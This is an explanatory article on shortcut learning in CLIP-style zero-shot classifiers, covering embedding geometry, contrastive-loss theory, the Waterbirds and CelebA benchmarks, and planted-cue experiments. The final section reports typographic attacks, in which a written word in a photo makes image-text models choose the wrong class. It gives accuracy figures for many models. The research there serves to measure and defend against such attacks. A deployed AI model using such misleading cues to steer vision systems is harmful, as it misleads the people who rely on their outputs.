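# Shortcut learning in semantic embeddings: how misleading cues affect zero-shot classification and detection

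## How zero-shot classification works and what a shortcut is

Shortcut learning happens when a model classifies things by a feature that merely accompanied a class in its training data, rather than by the features that define the class. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the example of a network trained on images that show cows almost only on grassland. The network may learn to identify cows by the grass and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

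A zero-shot classifier assigns an input to a class without having been given labelled examples of that class. It compares the input's vector with a vector for the name or description of each candidate class. If the input is a photo of a cow on grass and the vectors encode the grass as well as the cow, the grass also affects the comparison and can act as a shortcut.

### Embeddings and the zero-shot rule

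A semantic embedding is a vector for an image, a text or a class, placed so that things with similar meanings lie close together. Closeness usually means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors v and u, it equals v · u / (‖v‖ ‖u‖), so it doesn't depend on their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If both vectors have length one, the cosine equals their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates.

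In the notation of *SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a zero-shot classifier puts each class name into a template such as "a photo of a landbird", encodes the resulting texts as vectors u₁, u₂ and so on, and encodes the image as v. It then picks the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to v. Because this rule only ranks the classes, an image that resembles none of them still gets an answer. The ranking depends only on how similar the vectors are, regardless of why they are similar.

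With two classes and text vectors of equal length, the sign of v · (u₁ − u₂) determines the choice. The zero-shot classifier is therefore a linear classifier whose weights come from words, rather than from labelled pictures as in a supervised classifier. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's CLIP family of models, describes CLIP's text encoder in the same way, as generating the weights of a linear classifier from a description of the classes. If u₁ − u₂ points partly towards "water", water in the picture counts towards the first class.

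The text that stands for a class is called its prompt, and its wording affects accuracy. Radford and colleagues found that a class name alone was often ambiguous. For example, ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds called cranes. With the image encoder unchanged, putting the class name into the template "A photo of a ..." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3% over the name alone, and averaging the text vectors of 80 different prompts added a further 3.5%.

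### Two ways to build the shared space

The older design describes classes by attributes, properties that people can name and that many classes share. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, assembled the Animals with Attributes dataset for this design. According to ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification*, the dataset has 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attribute values for each kind. Usually, 40 of these are seen classes, with labelled images for training, and the other 10 are unseen classes used for testing.

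The original method first trains one classifier per attribute on the seen classes. Given a new image x, these classifiers estimate the probability of each attribute, and the method picks the unseen class whose attributes fit best. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017) give the formula in *Zero-Shot Learning*: the method chooses the class c with the largest product, over all attributes m, of p(aₘᶜ | x) / p(aₘᶜ), where aₘᶜ is the value of attribute m for class c. The denominator is how common that value is among the training classes, so matching a rare value counts for more than matching a common one.

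Later methods replace the separate attribute classifiers with a single matrix W, learned on the seen classes. They score an image against a class by θ(x)ᵀ W φ(y), where θ(x) is a vector of image features and φ(y) is the vector for the class. The class vector can hold attributes or come from a language model's representation of the class name. Changpinyo, Chao and Sha (2016) describe drawbacks of both in *Predicting Visual Exemplars of Unseen Classes for Zero-Shot Learning*. Word vectors come from text and hold little information about appearance. Attributes correspond better to how people define objects, but they are often correlated with each other, as "brown" and "wooden" are. If the training data contains few brown things that aren't wooden, a classifier for "wooden" can do well in training by detecting brown.

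CLIP learns to match images with text instead of using lists of properties. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on batches of 32,768 pairs. A batch of N pairs has N² possible matches between an image and a text. Training raises the cosine similarity of the N true matches and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. After training, the class names of any dataset can replace the captions.

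Each CLIP encoder ends in a linear projection into the shared space, so a CLIP score has the same form as the other design's score, θ(x)ᵀ W φ(y), apart from rescaling the embeddings to length one. CLIP differs in its training data, which changes what "unseen" means.

In the attribute literature, an unseen class is one with no training images. This strict task is hard. In 2016, Changpinyo and colleagues put the best reported accuracy on the full ImageNet, which has some 21,000 categories, at 1.5%. Radford and colleagues use "zero-shot" more broadly, for datasets the model did not train on. Their best CLIP model reached 76.2% on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. But they had collected CLIP's training data with 500,000 search queries, keeping up to 20,000 image-caption pairs for each. The queries included the entries of WordNet,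 the lexical database from which ImageNet takes its classes, and every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. An "unseen" class for CLIP is therefore one without labelled examples, though the training captions may have named it thousands of times.

Researchers in the stricter tradition also let some supposedly unseen test classes into training, because they computed image features with networks trained on ImageNet, which contained those classes. Xian and colleagues objected that this violates the idea of zero-shot learning, and proposed new splits without the overlap. *A Generative Model For Zero Shot Learning Using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2017) reports that the accuracy of all methods fell significantly on those splits.

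This distinction affects how a misleading cue can influence predictions for a new class. In an attribute-based system trained without any images of the class, the cue can only act through the attributes, for instance through a "wooden" detector that responds to brown. CLIP's training data may have included images of the class in its usual surroundings, captioned with its name, so CLIP could have learned to link the name directly to those surroundings.

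### Core features, spurious cues and shortcuts

A core feature is a property that makes something a member of its class, such as a bird's body shape. A spurious cue is a property that accompanies the class in the training data without defining it, such as water behind a waterbird. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines a spurious correlation as one between the target and any feature outside the task's set of relevant input features. Under this definition, a spurious cue would remain spurious even if it accompanied its class in every training image.

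Which features belong in the relevant set depends on the task. The lake is a spurious cue if the task is to sort birds by their own characteristics, but if the task is to sort them by habitat, the model should use the lake and the bird becomes the spurious cue. The survey also distinguishes cues that reflect real correlations from cues that are accidents of data collection. Waterbirds do appear on water more often than landbirds, so better sampling would not remove the water cue. It would remove a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures.

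A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue and fails when that cue no longer predicts the class. The first part of this definition comes from the 2024 survey, which defines a shortcut as a model's reliance on a spurious correlation to make its decision. The second part comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who define a shortcut by its behaviour, as a rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for language models too.

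Their toy experiment shows why standard benchmarks are not enough. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, so it had learned location. A person would have used shape, and counting white pixels would also have worked because the moons were smaller. All three rules fit the training images, and no test drawn from the same distribution can distinguish them.

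A drop in accuracy shows that a model fails, but it doesn't identify the cue responsible. A model might fail to recognize waterbirds on land because it relies on the background, because those pictures look unusual, or because some of the labels are wrong. To show that a model relies on a particular cue, researchers have to change that cue and keep the rest of the picture the same.

### A worked example in two dimensions

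Suppose the first coordinate of a vector represents the type of bird, positive for waterbirds and negative for landbirds, and the second represents the background, positive for water and negative for land. Suppose also that waterbirds mostly appeared with water in the training data, so the text vector for "waterbird" is (0.6, 0.8) and the one for "landbird" is (−0.6, −0.8). Both vectors have length one.

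An image of a waterbird on land has the vector (0.6, −0.8). Its score for "waterbird" is 0.6 × 0.6 + (−0.8) × 0.8 = 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. Its score for "landbird" is 0.28, so the rule misclassifies the image as "landbird".

With a clean pair of text vectors, (1, 0) for "waterbird" and (−1, 0) for "landbird", the same image scores 0.6 and −0.6 and is classified correctly. The table gives the scores for all four combinations of bird and background, with "waterbird" first and "landbird" second.

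| Image | Image vector | Scores with the skewed text vectors | Scores with the clean text vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00, −1.00 (right) | 0.6, −0.6 (right) |
| Waterbird on land | (0.6, −0.8) | −0.28, 0.28 (wrong) | 0.6, −0.6 (right) |
| Landbird on land | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.00, 1.00 (right) | −0.6, 0.6 (right) |
| Landbird on water | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.28, −0.28 (wrong) | −0.6, 0.6 (right) |

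The error depends on the image and text vectors together, so changing the image vectors can also fix it. Suppose the text vectors stayed skewed but the image encoder ignored backgrounds, so that the waterbird on land sat at (1, 0). The image would score 0.6 for "waterbird" and −0.6 for "landbird", and the rule would again classify it correctly.

Suppose a waterbird on land has image vector (a, −b) and the class texts are at (c, d) and (−c, −d), with a, b, c and d all positive. The rule classifies the image correctly when ac is larger than bd. In the example, ac is 0.36 and bd is 0.64, so the rule misclassifies it. Text vectors at (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, −0.6) would produce an exact tie, so a correction could leave much of the background component in the text vectors and still classify this image correctly.

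Ye and colleagues define multimodal spurious bias as a case where the image vector and the text vector are both tied to a feature that the caption doesn't mention, such as the land behind "a photo of a landbird". Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, measured a similar effect in a large CLIP model, using a distance that accounts for the spread of each set of images. On average, images of landbirds on water were closer to "a photo of a waterbird" than images of waterbirds on land were.

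The toy case has an axis labelled "background". Real embeddings have hundreds of unlabelled dimensions, and the direction for water may overlap with the direction for waterbirds. This makes a clean pair of text vectors much harder to find in CLIP than in the toy case.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and worst-group accuracy

A group is the set of examples that share a class and a value of the spurious cue. Two classes and two backgrounds make four groups, one for each row of the table. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. With the skewed text vectors, this accuracy is zero, although the classifier is right whenever the bird matches the background.

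Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to study this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut out birds from an existing photograph collection and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Water backgrounds were oceans or natural lakes, and land backgrounds were bamboo or broadleaf forests. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background, which leaves only 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 images. In the test set, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds so that there are enough images of the rare combinations to measure performance on them.

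*PRISM* (2025) describes CelebA as a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces with 40 annotated attributes. Sagawa and colleagues used hair colour, blond or dark, as the class and gender as the spurious cue. Of 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. Because these are real photographs, nobody could manufacture more images of blond men for the test. Gender also can't be cut out of the picture as a background can, because it doesn't occupy a separate region.

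Average accuracy on such data can be high even when a classifier fails on one group. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training data. The 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of that data, so a classifier that misclassified every waterbird on land and nothing else would average 98.8%. Their conventionally trained network averaged 97.3% on Waterbirds but 60.0% on the worst group, and 94.8% on CelebA but 41.1% on the worst group. Zero-shot CLIP has the same kind of gap. One large model that Ye and colleagues tested averaged 88.6% on Waterbirds but 27.6% on the worst group.

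Both datasets began as tests for supervised learning, where a model learns the misleading cue from the dataset's training set. Plain zero-shot CLIP does not train on that set, so the 95-to-5 skew does not affect its vectors. It receives only the test images and the class names. Any link it makes between waterbirds and water comes from its own web-scale training.

The class names may also affect what Waterbirds measures. A zero-shot classifier gets its classes as words, rather than as numbers like a supervised network, and "waterbird" and "landbird" contain the names of the backgrounds, "water" and "land". Some of the background may therefore enter the text vectors through the name alone, so Waterbirds may not be typical of other classes. Some of the dataset's labels are also wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*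 (2025) includes results on a version with corrected labels.

### What "detection" covers

The word "detection" covers four different tasks. Lampert and colleagues used "detect" for recognising classes without any training images of them, which is zero-shot classification. Out-of-distribution detection means flagging inputs that belong to none of the classes a system knows, which the plain zero-shot rule cannot do because it always assigns a class. Open-vocabulary object detection means locating objects in an image from text names, including names that had no labelled boxes in training. Generated-image detection means classifying images as "real" or "generated". In this last task, the core feature shifts from what a picture depicts to the traces that a camera or an image generator leaves in the pixels, and the depicted content becomes a spurious cue.

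## Theory: why training puts spurious cues into embeddings

Captions rarely mention everything in a picture. Someone who photographs a duck on a lake may write only "a duck", and nothing in the data marks which part of the picture the word refers to. Whether CLIP uses the water to recognize ducks depends on how much weight training gives the bird relative to the background, and theorists have reached opposite conclusions about this from almost the same model.

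### The contrastive loss

Researchers call CLIP's training objective a contrastive loss. Let vᵢ be the vector of image i and uᵢ the vector of its caption, both of length one. For N pairs, the standard form, as Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, write it, is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( e^(vᵢ·uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(vᵢ·uⱼ/τ) ) + log( e^(vᵢ·uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(vⱼ·uᵢ/τ) ) ]

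The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption for image i, and the second is the probability that it assigns to the correct image for caption i. The positive temperature τ controls how sharply these probabilities concentrate on the closest match.

Differentiating L with respect to uᵢ shows what training does to a caption's vector. Leaving aside the rescaling to length one, a training step moves uᵢ in the direction

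2vᵢ − Σₖ (pₖᵢ + qₖᵢ) vₖ

where pₖᵢ is the probability of caption i given image k, and qₖᵢ is the probability of image k given caption i. The caption moves towards its own image and away from the images that the model currently confuses with it.

At the start of training, the model scores matching and mismatched pairs about the same, so all these probabilities are about 1/N and the direction becomes 2(vᵢ − v̄), where v̄ is the average image embedding in the batch. Identical captions have identical text vectors, so the updates from all pictures captioned "a photo of a waterbird" add up. They move the caption's vector in the direction of those pictures' average embedding minus the batch average.

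Suppose the first image coordinate is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and the second is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. Half the birds are waterbirds, and 95% of each kind are on the matching background. The average waterbird picture is at (1, 0.9), since 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and the batch average is at (0, 0). The text vector for "waterbird" moves towards (1, 0.9), although no caption mentioned water. With a text vector of (1, 0.9), a waterbird on water, at (1, 1), scores 1.9, while a waterbird on land, at (1, −1), scores 0.1. If each kind of bird had appeared equally often on both backgrounds, the text vector would have moved towards (1, 0).

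Training also changes the image encoder. The encoder uses the same weights for every image, and for 95% of images, a stronger response to the background brings the image embedding closer to the caption embedding.

Later in training, the rare images of waterbirds on land have more influence because the model gets them wrong, and they shift the text vector back towards land. These images can cancel the vector's background component if the bird is always easy to recognise. Some of that component remains if the bird is sometimes small, blurred or half hidden, because the background still helps the model predict the caption.

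### A linear model

Two papers turn this argument into theorems by simplifying CLIP in the same way: *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) and *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024). Both replace each encoder with a matrix and use a linear version of the loss, which is the average similarity of the false pairs minus that of the true pairs, plus a penalty on large weights.

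This loss has a minimum that one can write down. Let M be the product of the two encoder matrices, and let C be the matrix whose entry Cᵢⱼ measures how strongly image feature i and caption feature j vary together in the training data. The loss is (ρ/2)‖M‖² minus the sum of the products of matching entries of M and C, where ρ sets the size of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives M = C/ρ. Up to a constant and a small error, the score between an image and a text is therefore

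score = Σᵢ Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ × (image feature i) × (text feature j)

Any image feature that accompanies a word in training raises the score for that word.

Both groups use nearly the same artificial data. The class y, say waterbird or landbird, is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature z₁ follows a normal distribution with mean y and variance σ². The background a is also +1 or −1, and the spurious cue z₂ follows a normal distribution with mean μa and variance s², so μ is the strength of the cue relative to the core feature. The background matches the class (a = y) with a probability p close to 1 in training, but is independent of the class in testing. The prompt for class y is (y, 0), which is the class average when backgrounds are balanced.

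For these data, C₁₁ = 1 + σ² and C₂₁ = μ(2p − 1). The score for "waterbird" is (1 + σ²)z₁ + μ(2p − 1)z₂, and the score for "landbird" is its negative. An average waterbird on land has features (1, −μ), so its score for "waterbird" is

1 + σ² − μ²(2p − 1)

The model classifies most waterbirds on land correctly if this is positive and incorrectly if it is negative. The table gives the accuracies for σ² = 1, with p very close to 1 and s very close to 0.

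| Strength of the cue, μ | Average score, bird on the usual background | Accuracy | Average score, bird on the other background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 93% | 1 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 4.25 | 98% | −0.25 | 45% |
| 2 | 6 | 99.9% | −2 | 16% |

### The theorem of Wang and colleagues

Wang and colleagues wanted to explain why CLIP models lost accuracy on photographs of animals against unusual backgrounds. Their theorem assumes a strong cue, μ ≥ (σ² + 2)/2, which they interpret as a background that fills a relatively large part of the image. It also assumes that the core feature varies more than the cue, that p approaches 1, and that the number of input dimensions is at least on the order of the number of training pairs.

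Under these assumptions, with a probability that approaches 1 as the training set grows, the zero-shot error on images whose background and class disagree is at least 1 − Φ(κ), minus a vanishing term. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

κ = (σ² + 2 − 2μp) / √((1 + σ²)²σ² + (2μp − 1)²s²)

The condition on μ makes κ zero or negative in the limit, so the model misclassifies at least about half of these images. It does well on images whose background matches their class.

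Wang and colleagues put 2μp − 1 in the matrix where their definition of the data gives μ(2p − 1). The two are equal only when μ = 1, but correcting this algebraic slip does not change the conclusion. When p is near 1, the corrected expression is negative if μ² exceeds 1 + σ², which their condition guarantees because (1 + σ²/2)² is larger than 1 + σ².

A bigger gap is that the theorem bounds CLIP's error but has no term for a supervised classifier. It therefore doesn't establish the claim Wang and colleagues draw from it, that the CLIP objective offers no more robustness than ordinary supervised training. CLIP could fail on most of the unusual images and still fail on fewer of them than a supervised model would, so the comparison has to come from experiments.

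The prompt (y, 0) is also a generous assumption, because it contains no background, so the background enters only through the learned weights. In practice the prompt's wording can add more background, as "waterbird" might. In *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, Mehta and Harchaoui (2025) treat the prompting strategy as a separate influence on accuracy, alongside the pretraining and test data. Ye and colleagues prove that a bias shared by the image and text vectors can make a trained CLIP model favour the wrong class.

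### The synthetic test

To check the theorem, Wang and colleagues built ColoredCOCO, which contains images of nine kinds of object on coloured backgrounds. In the training images, 80% of each class had the background colour assigned to that class, and the rest had one of ten other colours. In the test images, each class appeared on the eight colours assigned to the other classes. The researchers further trained two of OpenAI's pretrained CLIP models on the training images with CLIP's own loss. One version used captions that named only the object, and another used captions that also named the background colour. For comparison, they trained the same image encoders with ordinary class labels.

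| Model | Further training | Accuracy with training colours | Accuracy with changed colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None (zero-shot) | 69.7% | 68.3% |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP loss, object named | 95.7% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP loss, object and colour named | 94.1% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Class labels | 94.4% | 5.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | None (zero-shot) | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP loss, object named | 97.9% | 21.0% |
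| ViT-B/16 | CLIP loss, object and colour named | 97.1% | 1.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Class labels | 94.8% | 1.3% |

Random guessing among nine classes would give about 11% accuracy. Most of the retrained models did far worse, as one would expect if they followed the colour to the wrong class. CLIP's loss didn't prevent this. The one partial exception is ViT-B/16 with object-only captions, which kept 21% accuracy, compared with 1.3% under label training.

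However, the experiment tests further training on a small, skewed dataset, while the dispute is mainly about pretraining on hundreds of millions of varied captions. The zero-shot models, which had no further training, lost less than two points when the colours changed, so web-scale pretraining hadn't tied these objects to these colours.

Wang and colleagues also considered whether the text encoder caused the problem by representing the captions poorly. They repeated the comparison on coloured handwritten digits, replacing the captions with exact codes for the digit and the colour. With two classes, and with digit and colour each agreeing with the label 90% of the time, contrastive training reached 71.6% accuracy on randomly coloured digits and 50.1% when the colours were mostly reversed. Supervised training came within 0.1 points of both figures. With such codes, however, the contrastive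 loss reduces to two classification tasks, one for the digit and one for the colour, so a large difference would have been surprising.

### When captions help

Xue and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by setting μ to 1. The average score of a waterbird on land is then 2 + σ² − 2p, which is positive for every p. With σ = 1, they prove that CLIP's accuracy is at least 81% when backgrounds are balanced, where no classifier can exceed 85%. CLIP's accuracy is 69% on images whose background and class disagree. By an earlier theorem of Sagawa and others, a supervised classifier gets at most a third of those images right, because it relies more on the background, which varies less and so predicts the label more consistently.

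The two theorems therefore differ in how strong they assume the cue to be. With σ² = 1 and p near 1, the linear model goes from mostly right to mostly wrong as μ rises past √2, where the cue is about 40% stronger than the core feature. Real background cues may be weaker or stronger than this, and their strength may vary by class.

CLIP's advantage in this model comes from the term σ². Its loss also treats the captions of other waterbirds as false matches, so training has to separate one waterbird from another and gives more weight to features that vary from bird to bird. This works only if the captions describe that variation. In Xue and colleagues' analysis, the weight on the core feature falls from 1 + σ² towards 1 as captions describe the individual bird's appearance less often. If captions give only the general category, the average score of a waterbird on land drops to 2 − 2p, which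 is almost zero, so CLIP is close to guessing on these images even when the cue is no stronger than the bird.

Describing the background more fully doesn't help in the same way. The score for the prompt (y, 0) depends only on C₁₁ and C₂₁, which connect the image features to the class word, whereas details about the background change the other two entries of the matrix. Even if the caption describes the lake carefully, the word "waterbird" is still paired with images of water. This is consistent with the ColoredCOCO results, where captions that named the colour brought no benefit. The exact codes for the digits also contained no detail about differences within a class, so Xue and colleagues' theory predicts little gain there as well. The two groups therefore disagree less about these experiments than their papers' titles suggest.

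Captions can also help by mentioning objects from other classes. In an example from Xue and colleagues, most pictures labelled "tree" show green leaves, so a supervised classifier associates trees with green. Pictures of wolves may have bare trees in the background, and if their captions mention the trees, CLIP can learn that trees need not be green. In the corresponding theorem, the cue has strength α in its own class, and the features of one class appear in the others at a reduced strength β. CLIP reaches 100% accuracy if the number of classes is large enough and the captions mention enough of these extra features. Below that threshold its accuracy is at most 50%.

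For α = 10 and β = 1/3, values that Xue and colleagues use to show supervised training stuck at 60% or less, their condition requires more than 3,584 classes, even if the captions mention everything. Web data may well contain that many kinds of thing, but a small dataset does not.

Xue and colleagues tested how captions affect robustness using images of handwritten digits, where 99.5% of the training images had the background colour assigned to their class. CLIP-style training was more robust than supervised training when the captions were specific enough about the digits. Specifying the shade of the background made little difference, as the theory predicts. They then trained small networks on top of frozen encoders, using two collections of captioned photographs, and tested them on six altered versions of ImageNet. Replacing the captions with bare labels made the models less robust. The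 CLIP-style models did better on the altered images than one would expect from their accuracy on ordinary images, but they were less accurate than the supervised models on ordinary images, so the two methods had roughly comparable accuracy on the altered ones.

Cai and colleagues prove that leaving the background out of captions can help. In their model, an image shows all its meaningful properties, while its caption omits some and randomly alters others. At the optimum, the embeddings depend only on the properties that captions report faithfully. The embeddings exclude omitted properties, even those correlated with the reported ones.

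This seems to contradict the derivation from the contrastive loss, where the text vector could pick up water because the captions didn't mention it. The results differ because Cai and colleagues assume that every combination of properties has a nonzero probability, that the image shows the bird without noise, and that the encoders reach the optimum for unlimited data. Under these assumptions, the bird can match the caption perfectly, but water can't, because some waterbirds are on land. Even a few such exceptions are then enough to keep water out of the embeddings entirely. They may not be enough in practice, with only 56 such images and the bird half hidden in some of them.

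Their proof also replaces CLIP's loss with a related one that may have a different optimum, so they examine the practical loss only by experiment. An embedding that omits background information also can't be used for tasks that need it.

*From What to How* (2025) tested how well CLIP scores separate images of a class from images that contain only a misleading cue, and found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers. CLIP did significantly worse with ambiguous names and with text written in the image. The test cues included 50 known artefacts of one dataset, which may affect classifiers trained on that dataset more than CLIP.

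### Off-centre ellipsoids and cosine similarity

The arrangement of the vectors in space may matter as well as which features get into them. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) examined the 512-dimensional output of a CLIP model, before rescaling to length one, on a standard collection of captioned photographs. Images and captions formed two separate clouds, and two of the 512 coordinates were enough to tell them apart perfectly. Each cloud was a thin shell with almost nothing near its own centre. The shells were ellipsoids rather than spheres because the vectors varied much more in some directions than in others. Their means were also away from the origin, by 0.94 times the overall spread for images and 1.03 times for captions.

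Levi and Gilboa attribute the offset to false negatives, pairs that the loss treats as mismatched although they fit. If a batch holds several pictures of a plate of food, the caption of one may suit them all, so the loss penalises high confidence in any single match. When the mean is off-centre, a vector close to the mean direction is fairly similar to all the others, which lowers the model's confidence. Levi and Gilboa therefore predict that common themes, which produce more false negatives, lie nearer the mean than unusual ones. When they shifted the image cloud towards the origin, the loss fell for the pairs that the model already matched correctly and rose for the others. The total loss was lowest near the cloud's actual position.

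To test the prediction, they define conformity as a vector's average cosine similarity to all the others, and find that its correlation with the vector's similarity to the mean vector is 0.9998. A high correlation is expected, because averaging a vector's similarities to many others is nearly the same calculation as taking its similarity to their average. The evidence that conformity reflects how common something is comes more from the examples, in which high-conformity images show everyday scenes and low-conformity images show distinctive people or objects.

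Hasanebrahimi and colleagues apply this picture to spurious cues. Waterbirds on water are common and would lie near the centre of the distribution, while waterbirds on land would lie in its sparse outer parts. Cosine similarity ignores such differences in density. To make the point precisely, they model a cloud of vectors with the Kent distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on a sphere whose contours can be elliptical. The logarithm of its density at a point z is

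log p(z) = κ(γ₁·z) + β[(γ₂·z)² − (γ₃·z)²] + constant

Here γ₁ is the central direction, γ₂ and γ₃ are directions perpendicular to it and to each other, κ controls how tightly the vectors cluster around γ₁, and β controls how elongated the cloud is. Their proposition is that whenever β is not zero, two points can have the same cosine similarity to γ₁ but different likelihoods.

For example, the points (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8), with coordinates along γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃, both have a cosine of 0.6 with the central direction. Their log-densities differ by β(0.64 + 0.64) = 1.28β, so if β = 2, the first point is about 13 times as likely as the second. If images of waterbirds varied a lot in background and little in body shape, cosine similarity would give the same score to an image with an odd background and an image equally far off in shape, even though the first could be an ordinary member of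 the class and the second would be a very unlikely one.

The proposition compares two images under one class, whereas a zero-shot classifier compares two classes for one image. If both classes had clouds of the same shape and orientation, the term that cosine leaves out could be equal for both and cancel. Leaving it out causes errors when the clouds differ in the relevant directions. Levi and Gilboa's ellipsoids don't show how often this happens, because they describe all images or all captions together, before rescaling, and we can infer little from them about the shape of a single class on the sphere.

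### The span of the seen classes

Attribute-based systems learn a map from images to class vectors using only seen classes. The span of the seen classes is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding their class vectors. *Zero-Shot Recognition using Dual Visual-Semantic Mapping Paths* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2017) proves that if two unseen classes have the same orthogonal projection onto this span, such a system can't distinguish them.

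In the proof, the vector k of an unseen class is the sum of its projection u onto the span and a remainder r at right angles to the span. The map's output f(x) lies in the span, as it does for a linear map fitted by ordinary regularised least squares, so f(x) · r = 0 and the score f(x) · k equals f(x) · u. Two classes with the same u therefore get the same score for every image.

A small example has three attributes, "brown", "wooden" and "round", and two seen classes, a wooden desk at (1, 1, 0) and a white plate at (0, 0, 1). Every vector in the span of the seen classes has equal first and second coordinates. The unseen classes are a brown leather bag at (1, 0, 0) and a white-painted wooden chair at (0, 1, 0), which both project to (0.5, 0.5, 0). Any image mapped into this span therefore scores equally for both unseen classes. For example, an image at (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) scores 0.9 for each.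 Adding a brown clay pot at (1, 0, 1) to the seen classes solves the problem, because the three seen vectors span the whole space.

Attributes in real data seldom coincide perfectly, but Li and colleagues warn that the defect can appear when there are far fewer seen classes than unseen ones. In Animals with Attributes, the attribute vectors of the 40 seen classes span at most 40 of the 85 dimensions, so differences between new animals along the remaining directions can't affect the scores.

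The linear model of CLIP has the same limitation. If every training waterbird is on water, every landbird is on land, and neither feature varies within a class, all training images lie along one direction, (1, μ). With μ = 1, a waterbird on land at (1, −1) and a landbird on water at (−1, 1) both project to zero on that direction, so the model gives them the same score for "waterbird".

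## Experiments that plant a misleading cue

The theorems' predictions depend on how strong a cue is, which is hard to measure across hundreds of millions of web images. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding their own cue to an image and keeping the rest of it the same.

Some experiments add the cue only to test images, to find out whether an existing model responds to it. Others also add it to the training images to test whether a model learns the cue under a particular training method.

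### Written words

The best-known planted cue is a written word. As *Not What You Asked For* (2026) recounts, Goh and colleagues showed in 2021 that sticking a handwritten label on an object makes CLIP classify the object as whatever the label names. Researchers call this a typographic attack.

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of misleading words using 1,162 photographs of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock with the word "taxi". They made a clean version of each photograph by painting over the word in the colour of the note, and a synthetic version by printing the word back on in a standard font. The object, lighting and note stay the same, so only the word can explain a difference in a model's output.

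They ran 99 image-text models on the photographs. Each model had to choose between the name of the object and the written word, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. On average, the handwritten words lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points and the printed words by 36. The table gives the accuracy of some of these models. LAION-2B, CommonPool and WebLI are collections of image-text pairs from the web, and SigLIP is a family of CLIP-style models trained with a different loss.

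| Model | Training data | Word covered | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 99.1% | 62.5% | 48.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 97.6% | 39.7% | 20.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | CommonPool, unfiltered | 98.0% | 88.7% | 81.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | CommonPool, filtered with CLIP | 98.5% | 71.2% | 62.5% |
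| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |

OpenAI's models labeled images by the handwritten word more often than by the object. Model size made no noticeable difference, but training data did. The filtered CommonPool data contains only image-caption pairs that one of OpenAI's CLIP models scored as good matches, and training on it made the word much more likely to mislead a model. A plausible reason is that this CLIP model gives high scores to pictures whose visible text also appears in the caption, so the filter keeps more of those pictures.

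A small drop doesn't always mean a model is better at recognising objects. One weak model, trained on a small part of CommonPool, scored 74.7% with the word covered and 74.3% with it visible. It may not have learned to recognise written words. Models like this also lower the average drop.

Newer experiments have more classes for the model to choose from. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) took photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to write the name of a different class into each scene. Five CLIP encoders trained on LAION-2B identified the object in 55% to 62% of these pictures and chose the written class in 31% to 37%, so roughly three quarters or more of their errors were the written class.

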